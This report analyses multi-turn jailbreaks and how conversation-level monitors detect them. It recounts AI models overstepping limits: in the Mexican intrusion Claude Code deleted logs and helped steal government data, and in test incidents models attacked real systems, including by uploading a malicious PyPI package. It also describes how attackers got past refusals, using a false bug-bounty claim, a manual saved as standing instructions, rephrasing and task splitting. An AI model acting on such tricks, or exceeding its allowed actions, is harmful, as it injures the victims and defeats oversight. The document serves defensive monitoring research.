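Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude to break into Mexican government systems. *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), a post by Gambit Security, the Israeli start-up that uncovered the intrusion, reports nine affected institutions and 195 million stolen identities and tax records. The post attributes the intrusion to a small group, but several later accounts describe a single attacker.

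Gambit published a technical report in April. According to SOCRadar's summary, *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), the attacker sent 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, and the AI carried out 5,317 commands. Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes programs and runs commands on a computer, generated about three-quarters of the commands run on the victims' systems.

Miranda (2026), in *USMCA in the age of AI*, gives the most detailed account of how the attack began. The attacker told Claude that the work was part of a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The attacker also told Claude to make no damaging changes, delete the logs and turn off the command history. Claude resisted and asked for verification. In a transcript quoted in Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026),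 it called the instructions about logs and history "red flags" and pointed out that people doing real bug-bounty work need to document their actions.

Three minutes after the suspicious prompts, the attacker gave Claude a manual on penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) and asked it to add the manual to its standing instructions. Claude did so and then helped with the intrusion. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that the manual was 1,084 lines long and led Claude to delete history files automatically. If so, Claude accepted an instruction in the manual that it had just refused when the attacker gave it directly.

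### What the transcripts establish

According to published accounts of the transcripts, Claude objected, the attacker supplied the manual, and Claude then complied. Gambit inferred that the manual caused the compliance, according to Bloomberg. This is plausible, because saving a document looks like a smaller job than agreeing to hide evidence, and experiments suggest that supplied text can weaken refusal. But the claim about a bug bounty was still in the conversation history and may have contributed. Claude's replies are also partly random, so a third or fourth wording of the original request might have worked too.

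Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes a different route. Its analysts read logs from a server the attacker controlled and report that Claude refused at first, but the attacker kept changing the scenario until Claude cooperated. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Bloomberg that the hacker had kept probing Claude until a jailbreak worked. Both accounts seem to describe persistence more than a single decisive document. There were 34 sessions, so the firms may be describing different moments.

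Claude still resisted some requests after receiving the manual. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* quotes Gambit's Eyal Sela, who wrote that Claude "refused or resisted certain requests" throughout the campaign. Hackread adds that the attacker got around these refusals by rephrasing.

Accounts also differ over what took 40 minutes. Gambit Security says the attackers needed about 40 minutes to get past the guardrails, and Live Science repeats the figure as the time needed to jailbreak Claude. In SOCRadar's summary, the 40 minutes run from Claude's first refusal to the moment the attacker could execute commands on a government server, so they include the time spent breaking into the server. If Miranda's timing is right, winning Claude's initial cooperation took only a few of those minutes.

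It is also unclear whether the attacker improvised. Bloomberg says the attacker "changed strategies" after Claude objected, which suggests a reaction to the refusal. But SOCRadar reports signs of preparation from November 2025, including prompts written in advance, so the attacker may have planned to use the manual from the start.

Several of the institutions dispute that they were breached. Mexico's tax authority told Bloomberg that it had checked its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, the electoral institute said it had identified none in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied being breached. Monterrey's water utility said only that it had detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025. That doesn't contradict *AI in the Breach*, in which the industrial security company Dragos dates the break-in to January 2026. Dragos helped Gambit with that part of the investigation,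 analysed more than 350 files and found a significant compromise of the utility's office network, followed by a failed attempt to reach the systems that run its equipment.

### How the companies responded

Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that Anthropic feeds examples of malicious activity back into Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, included probes that can disrupt misuse.

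OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts, but said its tools had refused to help. This is hard to reconcile with SOCRadar's account of the technical report, in which the attacker sent data from 305 tax-authority servers to GPT-4.1 and got back 2,597 structured reports. OpenAI may have been referring only to the attempts it had identified. A request to describe a server's settings also looks like routine administration, so a model could easily answer one that was part of a break-in.

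### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an earlier campaign in which attackers posed as security professionals and split an intrusion into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Claude Code automated 80 to 90% of the work and that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

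This is more like the attack that Glukhov and colleagues tested, which broke a dangerous question into smaller ones, than like the sauce conversation. An attacker who escalates needs the model to take earlier turns into account, while one who splits a task benefits when the model sees as little of the rest as possible.

In both campaigns, the attacker falsely claimed to be a security professional. Claude had no way to confirm the claim, so helping on that basis was reliance in the sense used here. In Mexico, the claim wasn't enough by itself once the attacker had asked Claude to destroy evidence. The public description of the 2025 campaign rests mainly on Anthropic's own investigation, which makes it harder to tell how much the false identity and the task splitting each contributed.

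### False information without an attacker

Models can also act on false information that nobody intended as a trick. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems during security tests. In September, it added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

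In each test, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target's machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products, and nobody sent them further messages during the runs.

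The three models that Anthropic studied in depth handled the false statement differently:

- **Claude Mythos 5** kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
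- **An internal research model** spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. When it later recognised the mistake, it stopped the attack. This was partly luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name.

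In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude seemed to believe that the real targets were simulated. It revised this in September, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said it believed.

The revision drew on a closer reading of the models' reasoning, analyses of their internal activations, and reruns in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The false statement therefore can't fully explain its behavior. Mythos 5 also wasn't relying on the statement in the strict sense, because it had plenty of evidence against it. Anthropic attributes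 the behavior to recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions.

Opus 4.7 fits the idea of reliance better, although it relied on an assumption that it had permission. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. The false bug-bounty claim in Mexico was also about permission.

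In another test, Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool outputs from the incident, without anything that had come before them. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from a real system. The model therefore interpreted the same text differently after hours of work on a supposed simulation. The test doesn't show how much of this difference was due to the original false statement and how much to the model's own accumulated reasoning.

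Anthropic found that the same reasoning would also have misled a monitor designed to check models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have treated the surroundings as simulated and missed the Mythos 5 incident.

### How far the definition fits

None of these cases is as clear an example as the sauce conversation.

| Case | Forbidden goal | Supplied material | Movement towards the goal |
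|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican intrusion | Yes | Yes: the manual, and later data from the hacked systems | Yes, but probably not to win compliance |
| 2025 espionage campaign | Yes | Unclear: a false identity, but no reported draft or partial answer | Yes, but hidden by splitting the work |
| Mistaken-simulation incidents | No | Partly: a false statement about the surroundings | No: one set of instructions at the start |

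The Mexican intrusion meets all three conditions if they are read literally, but it also shows a weakness in the third. An intruder has to find a way in before taking any data, so the requests will move closer to the goal even if the intruder gives no thought to refusals. In Mexico, the attacker had Claude build a service for looking up taxpayers, and then a tool for forging tax certificates. Those requests came late because both tools depended on the stolen access.

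In the sauce conversation, by contrast, the early questions make the last one seem more reasonable. The Mexican attacker made one of the most suspicious requests, the one about destroying evidence, near the beginning. If the exchange before the manual was an attempt to escalate gradually, it failed. To separate such cases, the third condition would have to require that earlier steps make later ones more acceptable to the model, and a transcript alone can rarely prove that causal link.

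The manual is also unusual as supplied material because, like the hidden line in the cookbook, it contained orders for the model instead of a draft to improve. Unlike that line, the attacker supplied it openly. GPT-4.1's reports on the stolen server data fit the definition better. According to Live Science, the attacker passed them back to Claude, which used them in the next stage of the campaign.

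Saving the manual as standing instructions also let it influence later sessions, but Claude's objection probably stayed in the session where Claude raised it. A monitor that saw only one of the later sessions could have found the instructions but not the refusal that came before them.

The simulation incidents fall outside the definition because the testers had no forbidden goal and made no series of requests. The incidents do show that false information can contribute to serious harm without either. In 2026, Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario inside a real simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, showed the same kinds of behavior about 30% of the time.

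### Which attacks become public

The public record over-represents careless attackers. Gambit found the Mexican conversations because they were publicly accessible online. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated two hacking campaigns in Latin America and found that the operators had left their playbook and prompt history exposed online. One of the campaigns used a server that Oasis Security had linked to the Mexican intrusion. Attackers who protect their records are much less likely to appear in such reports, and they may use different methods.

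Developers' own reports have a different gap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations the company identified and disrupted, so it leaves out any its monitoring missed. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the report gives no broader figures for the scale of misuse. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell how often attackers try a given method or how often it succeeds.

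Security companies also have a commercial interest in which cases they publicise, and this favours large, dramatic break-ins. Gambit released its findings alongside news of $61 million in funding, though other firms' analyses support much of its account.

Whether a dependency-building attack is recorded probably depends most on the type of harm. A computer break-in leaves damaged systems, stolen files and victims who may investigate. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a model by asking it to correct a draft may leave only a conversation that looks like an expert at work. The shortage of clear examples is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

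This bias affects the simulation incidents less, because Anthropic searched its own records for them. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the fourth incident. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That search covered tests and training runs, so it does not measure how often customers misuse the models.

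## What a conversation-level monitor has to measure

Anthropic found the simulation incidents by searching old records, but a monitor meant to stop an attack has to classify the conversation while it is still going on. The result depends on how much of the conversation the monitor receives and how it combines evidence from separate turns.

### How much the monitor can see

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish three observation scopes. A turn-level monitor inspects the latest message and reply, a session-level monitor inspects the full history of one session, and a cross-session monitor links several sessions, or several branches of one conversation, and inspects them together.

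| Scope | Attacks that become visible | In the recipe case |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | Requests or replies that are recognisably forbidden by themselves | The user asks for last year's winning recipe by name |
| One session | Dialogue escalation and most strategy refinement | The corrected list and the quantities add up to the recipe |
| Linked sessions | Trajectory branching and session splitting | Separate sessions cover the vegetables, the seasoning and the quantities |

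The survey's experiments measured how often attacks succeed, not how well monitors detect them, so these assignments are based on reasoning about how the attacks work.

Most dependency-building attacks should be visible within one session, unless the user pastes the answer from one session into another. A session-level monitor would then receive a detailed list from the user, with no sign that the assistant wrote it. Linking the two sessions solves this, but the operator needs a way to know they belong together, such as a shared account, and has to keep more of its users' conversations for longer.

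*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) formally defines the sessions that a turn-level monitor misses. The definition uses a risk score g, computed from one turn alone, and a score G that also uses the earlier turns. A session fits the definition if it breaks a policy as a whole, g stays below its threshold at every turn, and G reaches its own threshold at some turn. A G that flags every conversation meets the last condition, so that condition is informative only alongside a limit on how many legitimate sessions G may flag.

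### From turn scores to a conversation score

Several published monitors score each turn and then combine the scores. In *THRD* (2026), for example, a model rates each request from 1 to 5. Suppose a monitor in the cooking contest scores each turn from 0 to 1, and the attacker spreads the sauce conversation over five turns. All the scores here are invented.

| Turn | The user's request | Score x_t | Cumulative sum S_t |
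|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A general question about tomato sauces | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | Whether anything looks wrong in a list of five ingredients | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | What is still missing from the list | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 4 | What order the ingredients go into the pan | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 5 | How much of each would serve four people | 0.6 | 0.65 |

The simplest rule takes the maximum, which is 0.6. This is the same as checking each turn separately, so with a threshold of 0.7 the monitor never raises an alarm. The maximum works well for a single blunt request in a long conversation but doesn't measure build-up across turns.

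Averaging the five scores does worse: it gives 0.41, and a longer harmless opening would lower that further. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proves that if every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 whether there is one turn or twenty, however the turns are weighted. The paper calls this the weighted average ceiling. Because of it, the average over a run of mildly suspicious turns can never cross a threshold that none of them crosses alone.

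Corll's alternative starts from the highest turn score and adds up to 0.45, depending on the share of turns with any suspicious content. It adds more for several kinds of suspicious phrase, for scores that keep rising and for near-repeats of the same message. Four turns at 0.5 then score 0.95, well above the threshold of 0.7. The formula depends on most ordinary turns scoring exactly zero, as they do in Corll's system, which looks for known attack phrases. With the invented scores, it would block the sauce conversation at turn 2 (0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75), when the user has only pasted in a list. Phrase matching also missed every attack in two datasets whose attackers used innocuous wording, and no rule for combining scores can recover evidence missing from the scores themselves.

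A third option is to measure the trend in the scores. The best-fitting line through the five scores rises by 0.1 per turn, which is suspicious even though each score is moderate. But a line through two or three noisy scores is unreliable, so a trend takes time to establish. Mishra and colleagues track whether the model's refusals are declining, over a window of six turns by default. By their own analysis, the signal can't respond until at least six turns after the decline begins, so it couldn't respond during the sauce conversation, which lasts only five turns.

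The cumulative sum adds up suspicion as the conversation goes on:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

Here k, the allowance, is the highest score a turn can have without adding to the sum, and h is the alarm threshold. With k = 0.3 and h = 0.5, the sum stays at zero for two turns, then climbs to 0.15, 0.35 and 0.65, and the monitor raises an alarm at turn 5. The floor at zero prevents a long stretch of harmless chat from offsetting later suspicious turns. Turns that score below k lower the sum, so the effect of one odd question soon fades. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the same kind of rule within a single prompt because the rule responds to sustained rises and not to brief spikes.

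The rule dates from 1954, when the statistician Ewing Page published it. In the classical form, which *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets out, a log-likelihood ratio takes the place of x_t − k:

Z_t = log[f_1(turn t) / f_0(turn t)]

This compares how probable the turn is in an attack (f_1) and in an ordinary conversation (f_0). If both probabilities are known and the turns are independent, the sum gives the shortest possible detection delay for a given rate of false alarms. In a chat, however, nobody knows the probabilities, and each message responds to the reply before it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests looking for a change in how each turn depends on the past. In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use an approximation that converts each turn's risk score r into log-odds, log[r/(1 − r)],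 and sets k to the average log-odds in harmless conversations.

### A false alarm on an honest expert

Now suppose the professional cook is working on her own sauce, and each of her questions scores 0.4 because they all concern ingredients and quantities. Every turn adds 0.1 to the sum, which reaches 0.5 at turn 5 and triggers a false alarm at turn 6, when it reaches 0.6. Her questions never became more suspicious, and none scored as high as the attacker's last three. Any user whose scores stay above k will set off an alarm if the conversation goes on long enough.

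The other rules don't reliably separate the two users either. The users' average scores are almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.40. The trend does separate them, but only because the scores invented for the cook are flat. A cook who moves from a rough draft to exact quantities would probably have rising scores too.

Adjusting the settings can fix this example. With k = 0.4 and h = 0.3, the attacker's sum reaches 0.35 at turn 5 and triggers the alarm, while the cook's stays at zero. But a second expert with a steady 0.45 would trigger a false alarm at turn 7, and an attacker who stayed at 0.4 would never trigger the alarm. Choosing k means deciding how much suspicion is normal, and the average over all harmless conversations may be too low a baseline for people who ask technical questions all day.

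### Early alarms or certain ones

An alarm at turn 5 can still keep the quantities from the user if the monitor checks the reply before the user sees it. It comes too late to keep the anchovy secret, because the assistant disclosed it at turn 2. Yan and colleagues measure this timing with the detection lead, which is the turn of the first harmful reply minus the turn of the alarm. In the sauce conversation, the lead is 0 if only the full recipe counts as harmful, and −3 if any secret ingredient does.

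The operator can get earlier alarms by lowering h. With k still at 0.3, the first alarms come at these turns:

| Threshold h | Attacker | Honest cook |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
| 0.3 | Turn 4 | Turn 4 |
| 0.1 | Turn 3 | Turn 2 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches the attacker two turns sooner but interrupts the cook four turns sooner, before the attacker has triggered anything. Yan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they removed the cumulative sum from their detector. The average lead grew from 1.11 turns to 1.49, but the false positive rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%.

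*PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) represented automated Crescendo attacks as paths through a space of meanings and predicted better than chance, from as few as two turns, whether an attack would succeed. The signal was weak. With every conversation cut to six turns, only about 30% of the attacks predicted to succeed did so, compared with 22% of all attacks in the sample. The study also compared successful attacks with failed ones, which is a different problem from telling attackers apart from honest users.

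An operator can derive the monitor's threshold from the share of attacks it wants to stop. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, use example attacks labelled with the turn where the first harmful reply appears. They choose the least strict threshold at which the monitor would have stopped at least (n + 1)γ of the n examples in time, where γ is the target share. With 60 examples and a target of 95%, the monitor has to stop 58. It will then stop a new attack in time with at least 95% probability, provided the attack comes from the same mix as the examples.

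This guarantee does not cover legitimate users, and a monitor that blocks every conversation satisfies it. With fewer than 19 examples, blocking every conversation is the only way to meet a 95% target, because (n + 1)γ is then larger than n. The condition about the mix of attacks also matters. When Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold using some attack strategies and tested it on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

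### How many alarms would be real

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and the monitor detects 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. In a million conversations, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate conversations. About 0.9% of its 10,094 alarms are real.

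In general, if π is the share of conversations that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With d at 95% and f at 1%, the answer depends heavily on π:

| Conversations that are attacks | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 8% | 89% |
| 2% | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

The top row uses a figure from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which reports that roughly 8% of queries in real deployments are malicious. That figure covers every kind of malicious query, so dependency-building attacks must be rarer, but nobody has measured how much rarer. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented.

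Intrusion detection systems have the same problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a system that detected every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed intrusions do. The same is true in the chatbot example, where perfect detection would raise the share of real alarms only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while halving the false positive rate would nearly double it to 1.9%. For half its alarms to be real, the monitor could flag at most about one legitimate conversation in 10,500. Axelsson also expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore every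 alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate.

A quoted false positive rate can also mislead if readers don't know what it counts. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of turns will flag about 18% of legitimate 20-turn conversations if its errors are independent (1 − 0.99^20). A rate of 1% across all users could also be consistent with a much higher rate for experts. If experts are 2% of users, a monitor that flagged half of them and nobody else would still have an overall rate of 1%.

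Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured both effects in a related setting, where the detector reads the record of an AI agent's actions. One detector would rank a random attack above a random legitimate case 88% of the time, but if 2% of cases were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one. When only the proportion of legitimate cases designed to look like attacks changed, the share of alarms that were real varied from 3.9% to 11.7%. An operator whose users include many security professionals or chemists can expect results nearer the lower end.

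### Signals that might reveal reliance

None of the scoring rules above records where the material in a conversation came from or how much the assistant's work depends on it. Four proposed signals, all untested, might help with this.

The monitor first has to track who introduced each specific detail. It would list the ingredients and quantities and record whether the user or the assistant mentioned each one first. It would also have to record confirmations and corrections, since answering "yes" can reveal as much as naming the ingredient. In the sauce conversation, this record would show that the user supplied five ingredients and the assistant contributed the anchovy and everything after it. The closest tested method is the graph that Mishra and colleagues use to track how much the model has disclosed about each person or organisation. Its score gives sensitive details more weight and rises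 faster as a profile nears completion. The graph doesn't record who supplied a detail, and it can give harmless conversations about famous people such as Marie Curie higher scores than attacks on fictional targets.

A monitor could also estimate how much the case for answering depends on claims the assistant can't check. It could score the latest request twice, once with the full history and once without the user's statements about who they are and what the answer is for. A large difference would mean that the request looks acceptable mainly because of those statements. This is a useful measure of how badly things would go if the user were lying, but it doesn't distinguish a liar from the cook who really is developing her own sauce.

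The third candidate is rising specificity. The sauce conversation starts with tomato sauces in general and ends with amounts for four people. Mishra and colleagues measure the distance in meaning between the current turn and the user's original purpose, but that distance would probably stay small here because the conversation stays on tomato sauce. A better measure might be the number of different answers that would satisfy each request, which falls as requests become more specific.

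The fourth signal is a user asking the assistant to correct a version of something it has refused to provide. If the assistant declines to reveal the recipe and the user soon pastes in a draft of it, the draft is more suspicious than it would be on its own. Something similar happened in the Mexican intrusion, where Claude objected to instructions about deleting records and similar instructions reportedly reappeared in the manual. This may be the most useful of the four signals, because the honest cook has no reason to ask for the secret recipe. The monitor has to keep its own record of refusals, since attack programs such as Foot-In-The-Door delete refused requests from the history. The signal also misses attackers who never provoke a refusal, and it can flag honest users, who often reword a question after an assistant wrongly refuses it.

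Combining the signals would be a separate problem. Mishra and colleagues added their three signals using fixed default weights. On their broadest benchmark, the weighted sum ranked attacks above harmless sessions only slightly more often than chance.

### Why escalation doesn't reveal intent

The value of escalation as evidence of an attack depends on how often honest users also escalate. Suppose 90% of attacks and 30% of legitimate conversations escalate. Observing escalation then triples the odds of an attack, for example from about 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000. If experts escalate as often as attackers do, escalation in an expert's conversation is not evidence of an attack.

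Experts may well escalate that often, because the order of their work requires it. A security engineer, for example, has to find a flaw before testing how much damage it allows. A user's intent can also change during a conversation without leaving any trace.

Somebody still has to decide what the labels mean when a detector is trained on labelled conversations. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) points out that some datasets count any malicious attempt as a jailbreak and others only a successful one. Unless researchers know who wrote a conversation and why, they have to judge from the text whether it was an attempt, so the detector may learn what looks malicious to the person labelling. The choice of harmless examples also affects what the detector learns. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation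 on the same topic as each attack, so that their detector couldn't rely on the topic. But they regenerated any of these conversations in which a safety classifier flagged a turn, which removed the harmless conversations that looked most like attacks.

One version of *THRD* requires the scoring model to consider both a benign and a harmful interpretation of each request, and to give the lower score unless something concrete in the request's structure supports the harmful one. This should protect users with innocent requests, but also attackers whose messages have a believable innocent explanation. A dependency-building attack provides such an explanation by presenting the forbidden content as the user's own draft.

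A monitor is more reliable when it measures what the assistant has disclosed, because that is in the conversation history. In the cooking contest, it can compare the replies with the secret recipe and raise an alarm once the assistant reveals the anchovy, without deciding whether the user is a thief or a cook. For a computer security question, the same measurement can show that the replies now amount to a working attack, but not whether this user should have it.

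## How well detectors work on whole conversations

Researchers usually test a detector on conversations already labelled as attacks or as harmless. They report the share of attacks it detects, its false positive rate and often its AUC, the probability that it scores a random attack above a random harmless conversation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so a detector with a high AUC can still be unusable at the threshold its operator picks. Fewer studies measure how far into a conversation the detector raises the alarm.

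### Reading the messages, then the conversation

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, from the security company Zscaler, describes a detector that works in two stages to save computation. The computation needed to compare every token with every other grows quickly as a conversation gets longer. A conversation of 24 messages, each 256 tokens long, requires about 38 million comparisons in each layer of the network.

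In the first stage, a small language model processes each message separately, with a tag showing whether the user or the assistant wrote it. It produces a vector summarising the message and a vector for each token. In the second stage, a smaller network processes the summaries in order and compares them, so it can detect patterns such as a user returning to a refused topic. It can also use the token vectors from any message. It then estimates the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

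The team trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks. In 4,986 of the attacks, the user starts on a harmless topic and gradually steers towards a harmful one. Another 9,839 are shorter conversations in which each request is slightly more specific or harmful than the last. In the largest group, of 24,392, the user presents harmful requests as something respectable, such as academic research. The test set had 14,038 other conversations, 5,856 of them attacks.

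| Detector | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| The same first stage, with the summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, latest four messages only | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The second row is the most informative comparison, because both versions read the individual messages with the same kind of model and differ in how they combine the results. Averaging lowers detection by 16.5 percentage points, which fits Corll's argument that averages hide build-up. The comparison with Claude is less fair, because the two-stage detector had trained on the same kinds of attack as in the test and on harmless chats from several of the same collections. The team removed test conversations that shared their opening or closing messages with a training conversation, but this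 doesn't remove similarities in style.

Another version compared the summaries but couldn't check the original wording. It detected 90.8% of attacks, nearly as many as the full detector, but its false positive rate rose to 5.1%. According to the paper, a detector that is sensitive to the structure of a conversation also flags harmless instructional ones. The professional cook's conversation about her sauce is an example.

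The paper defines the turn at which the detector would raise an alarm but doesn't measure it. The detector assessed each conversation once, using everything except the assistant's last reply.

The team also found that the detector gave more weight to later messages in attacks than in safe conversations, and suggested that the detector had learned to recognise escalation. Another possible explanation is that the attacks were longer, since only long conversations have late messages.

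### Length as a false clue

Ozmen and Majumdar show how much conversation length can distort a result. They traced 7,525 Crescendo attacks as paths through a space of meanings. Simple classifiers could distinguish successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.99, using features of each path such as its total length, the distance from start to finish and the longest steady movement in one direction.

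Nearly all of that came from the number of turns. Successful attacks stopped as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the eight-turn limit. Removing the turn count from the features made no difference, because path length also increases with the number of turns.

When the researchers cut every conversation to six turns, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, and with only the first two turns it was 0.61. Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier from Meta, did no better than chance on the first four turns. The six-turn test could include only attacks that lasted at least six turns, roughly 640 of the 5,200 successful ones, so it provides little evidence about attacks that succeed quickly.

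### A single-prompt detector in dialogue

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tests whether GradSafe, a detector for single prompts, can be reused on conversations. GradSafe places an agreeable opening such as "Sure" after the prompt and calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely. These changes tend to point in a similar direction for harmful prompts, so GradSafe scores a new prompt by how closely its changes match that direction.

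The researchers scored each conversation by applying GradSafe to every run of one or more consecutive user messages, leaving out the assistant's replies, and taking the highest score. The attacks were 537 conversations written by the human testers of Li, Han and colleagues. There were two sets of harmless conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the first, which had 183 conversations on subjects such as cooking and travel. The second was a sample of 2,000, matched to the attacks in length, from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

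| Measure | Synthetic harmless chats | Real harmless chats |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, three messages at a time | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| AUC, all messages at once | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| False positive rate, three messages at a time | 8.7% | 90.9% |

Both false positive rates use the threshold that worked best on the synthetic chats. An operator who used that threshold would have blocked nine out of ten real conversations. Most of the synthetic chats were only two turns long, so the gap between the two rates reflects differences in length as well as realism. A manual check found jailbreak templates in some of the WildChat conversations, so not every alarm on them was a false positive.

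On Llama 3.1 8B, this detector's AUC was 0.81 when it scored one message at a time, and it fell as the researchers added messages. They think the harmless text dilutes the signal. On Qwen2.5-7B, the detector worked best when it scored all the messages together, but its AUC was only 0.59.

The results were worst for the 149 successful Crescendo attacks. Scoring one message at a time gave an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. Scoring three at a time gave 0.31, so GradSafe usually rated an attack as safer than an ordinary chat. The user's messages in these attacks read like normal questions, and the harmful content appears in the replies, which were not part of GradSafe's input. This problem would be less extreme in a dependency-building attack because the user supplies some of the material, but in the sauce conversation the anchovy still comes from the assistant.

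Other detectors do better when given the conversation history. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested one on each user message alone and then on all the user's messages so far. Including the earlier messages cut its false positive rate from 51.2% to 22.0% and the share of attacks it missed from 6.3% to 4.2%. These percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 82 harmless conversations, so the exact figures are uncertain. The classifier this detector was meant to improve on detected every attack, but only because it flagged every conversation.

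*SpecGuard* (2026) found similar weaknesses in two existing safety classifiers, which detected 54% to 68% of the attacks in two collections of dialogues and wrongly flagged 12% to 24% of the harmless dialogues. SpecGuard's own monitor also uses evidence about how events follow one another across turns. Using this evidence, it detected 25, 172 and 184 more attacks on three datasets, with 1, 14 and 5 more false alarms, respectively. It also detected more attacks by the midpoint of the conversation.

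A rule that accumulates evidence can still fail if the evidence is poor. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a cumulative-sum monitor flagged 12.1% of successful attacks and 15.1% of clean conversations.

### Memory across requests and accounts

When an attacker splits a task into separate requests, a detector needs some memory of the earlier ones, which engineers call state. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test for such detectors in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They took biology and computer security questions that leading models refuse and broke them into smaller questions that look harmless. For comparison, they also broke up questions on similar subjects that the models answer.

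Llama Guard 3, judging one small question at a time, reached an AUC of only 0.60. Training it on examples of the attack raised that to 0.76. Llama Guard then scored all of a user's past questions, between 10 and 400 of them, and kept up to 30 of the most suspicious for a model to judge together. With the trained Llama Guard as judge, the AUC rose only to 0.79, but with the more capable Llama-3-70B it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Judging past questions together seems to help most when the judge can work out what they have in common. False positives still rose significantly when harmful questions made up only a small part of a user's traffic.

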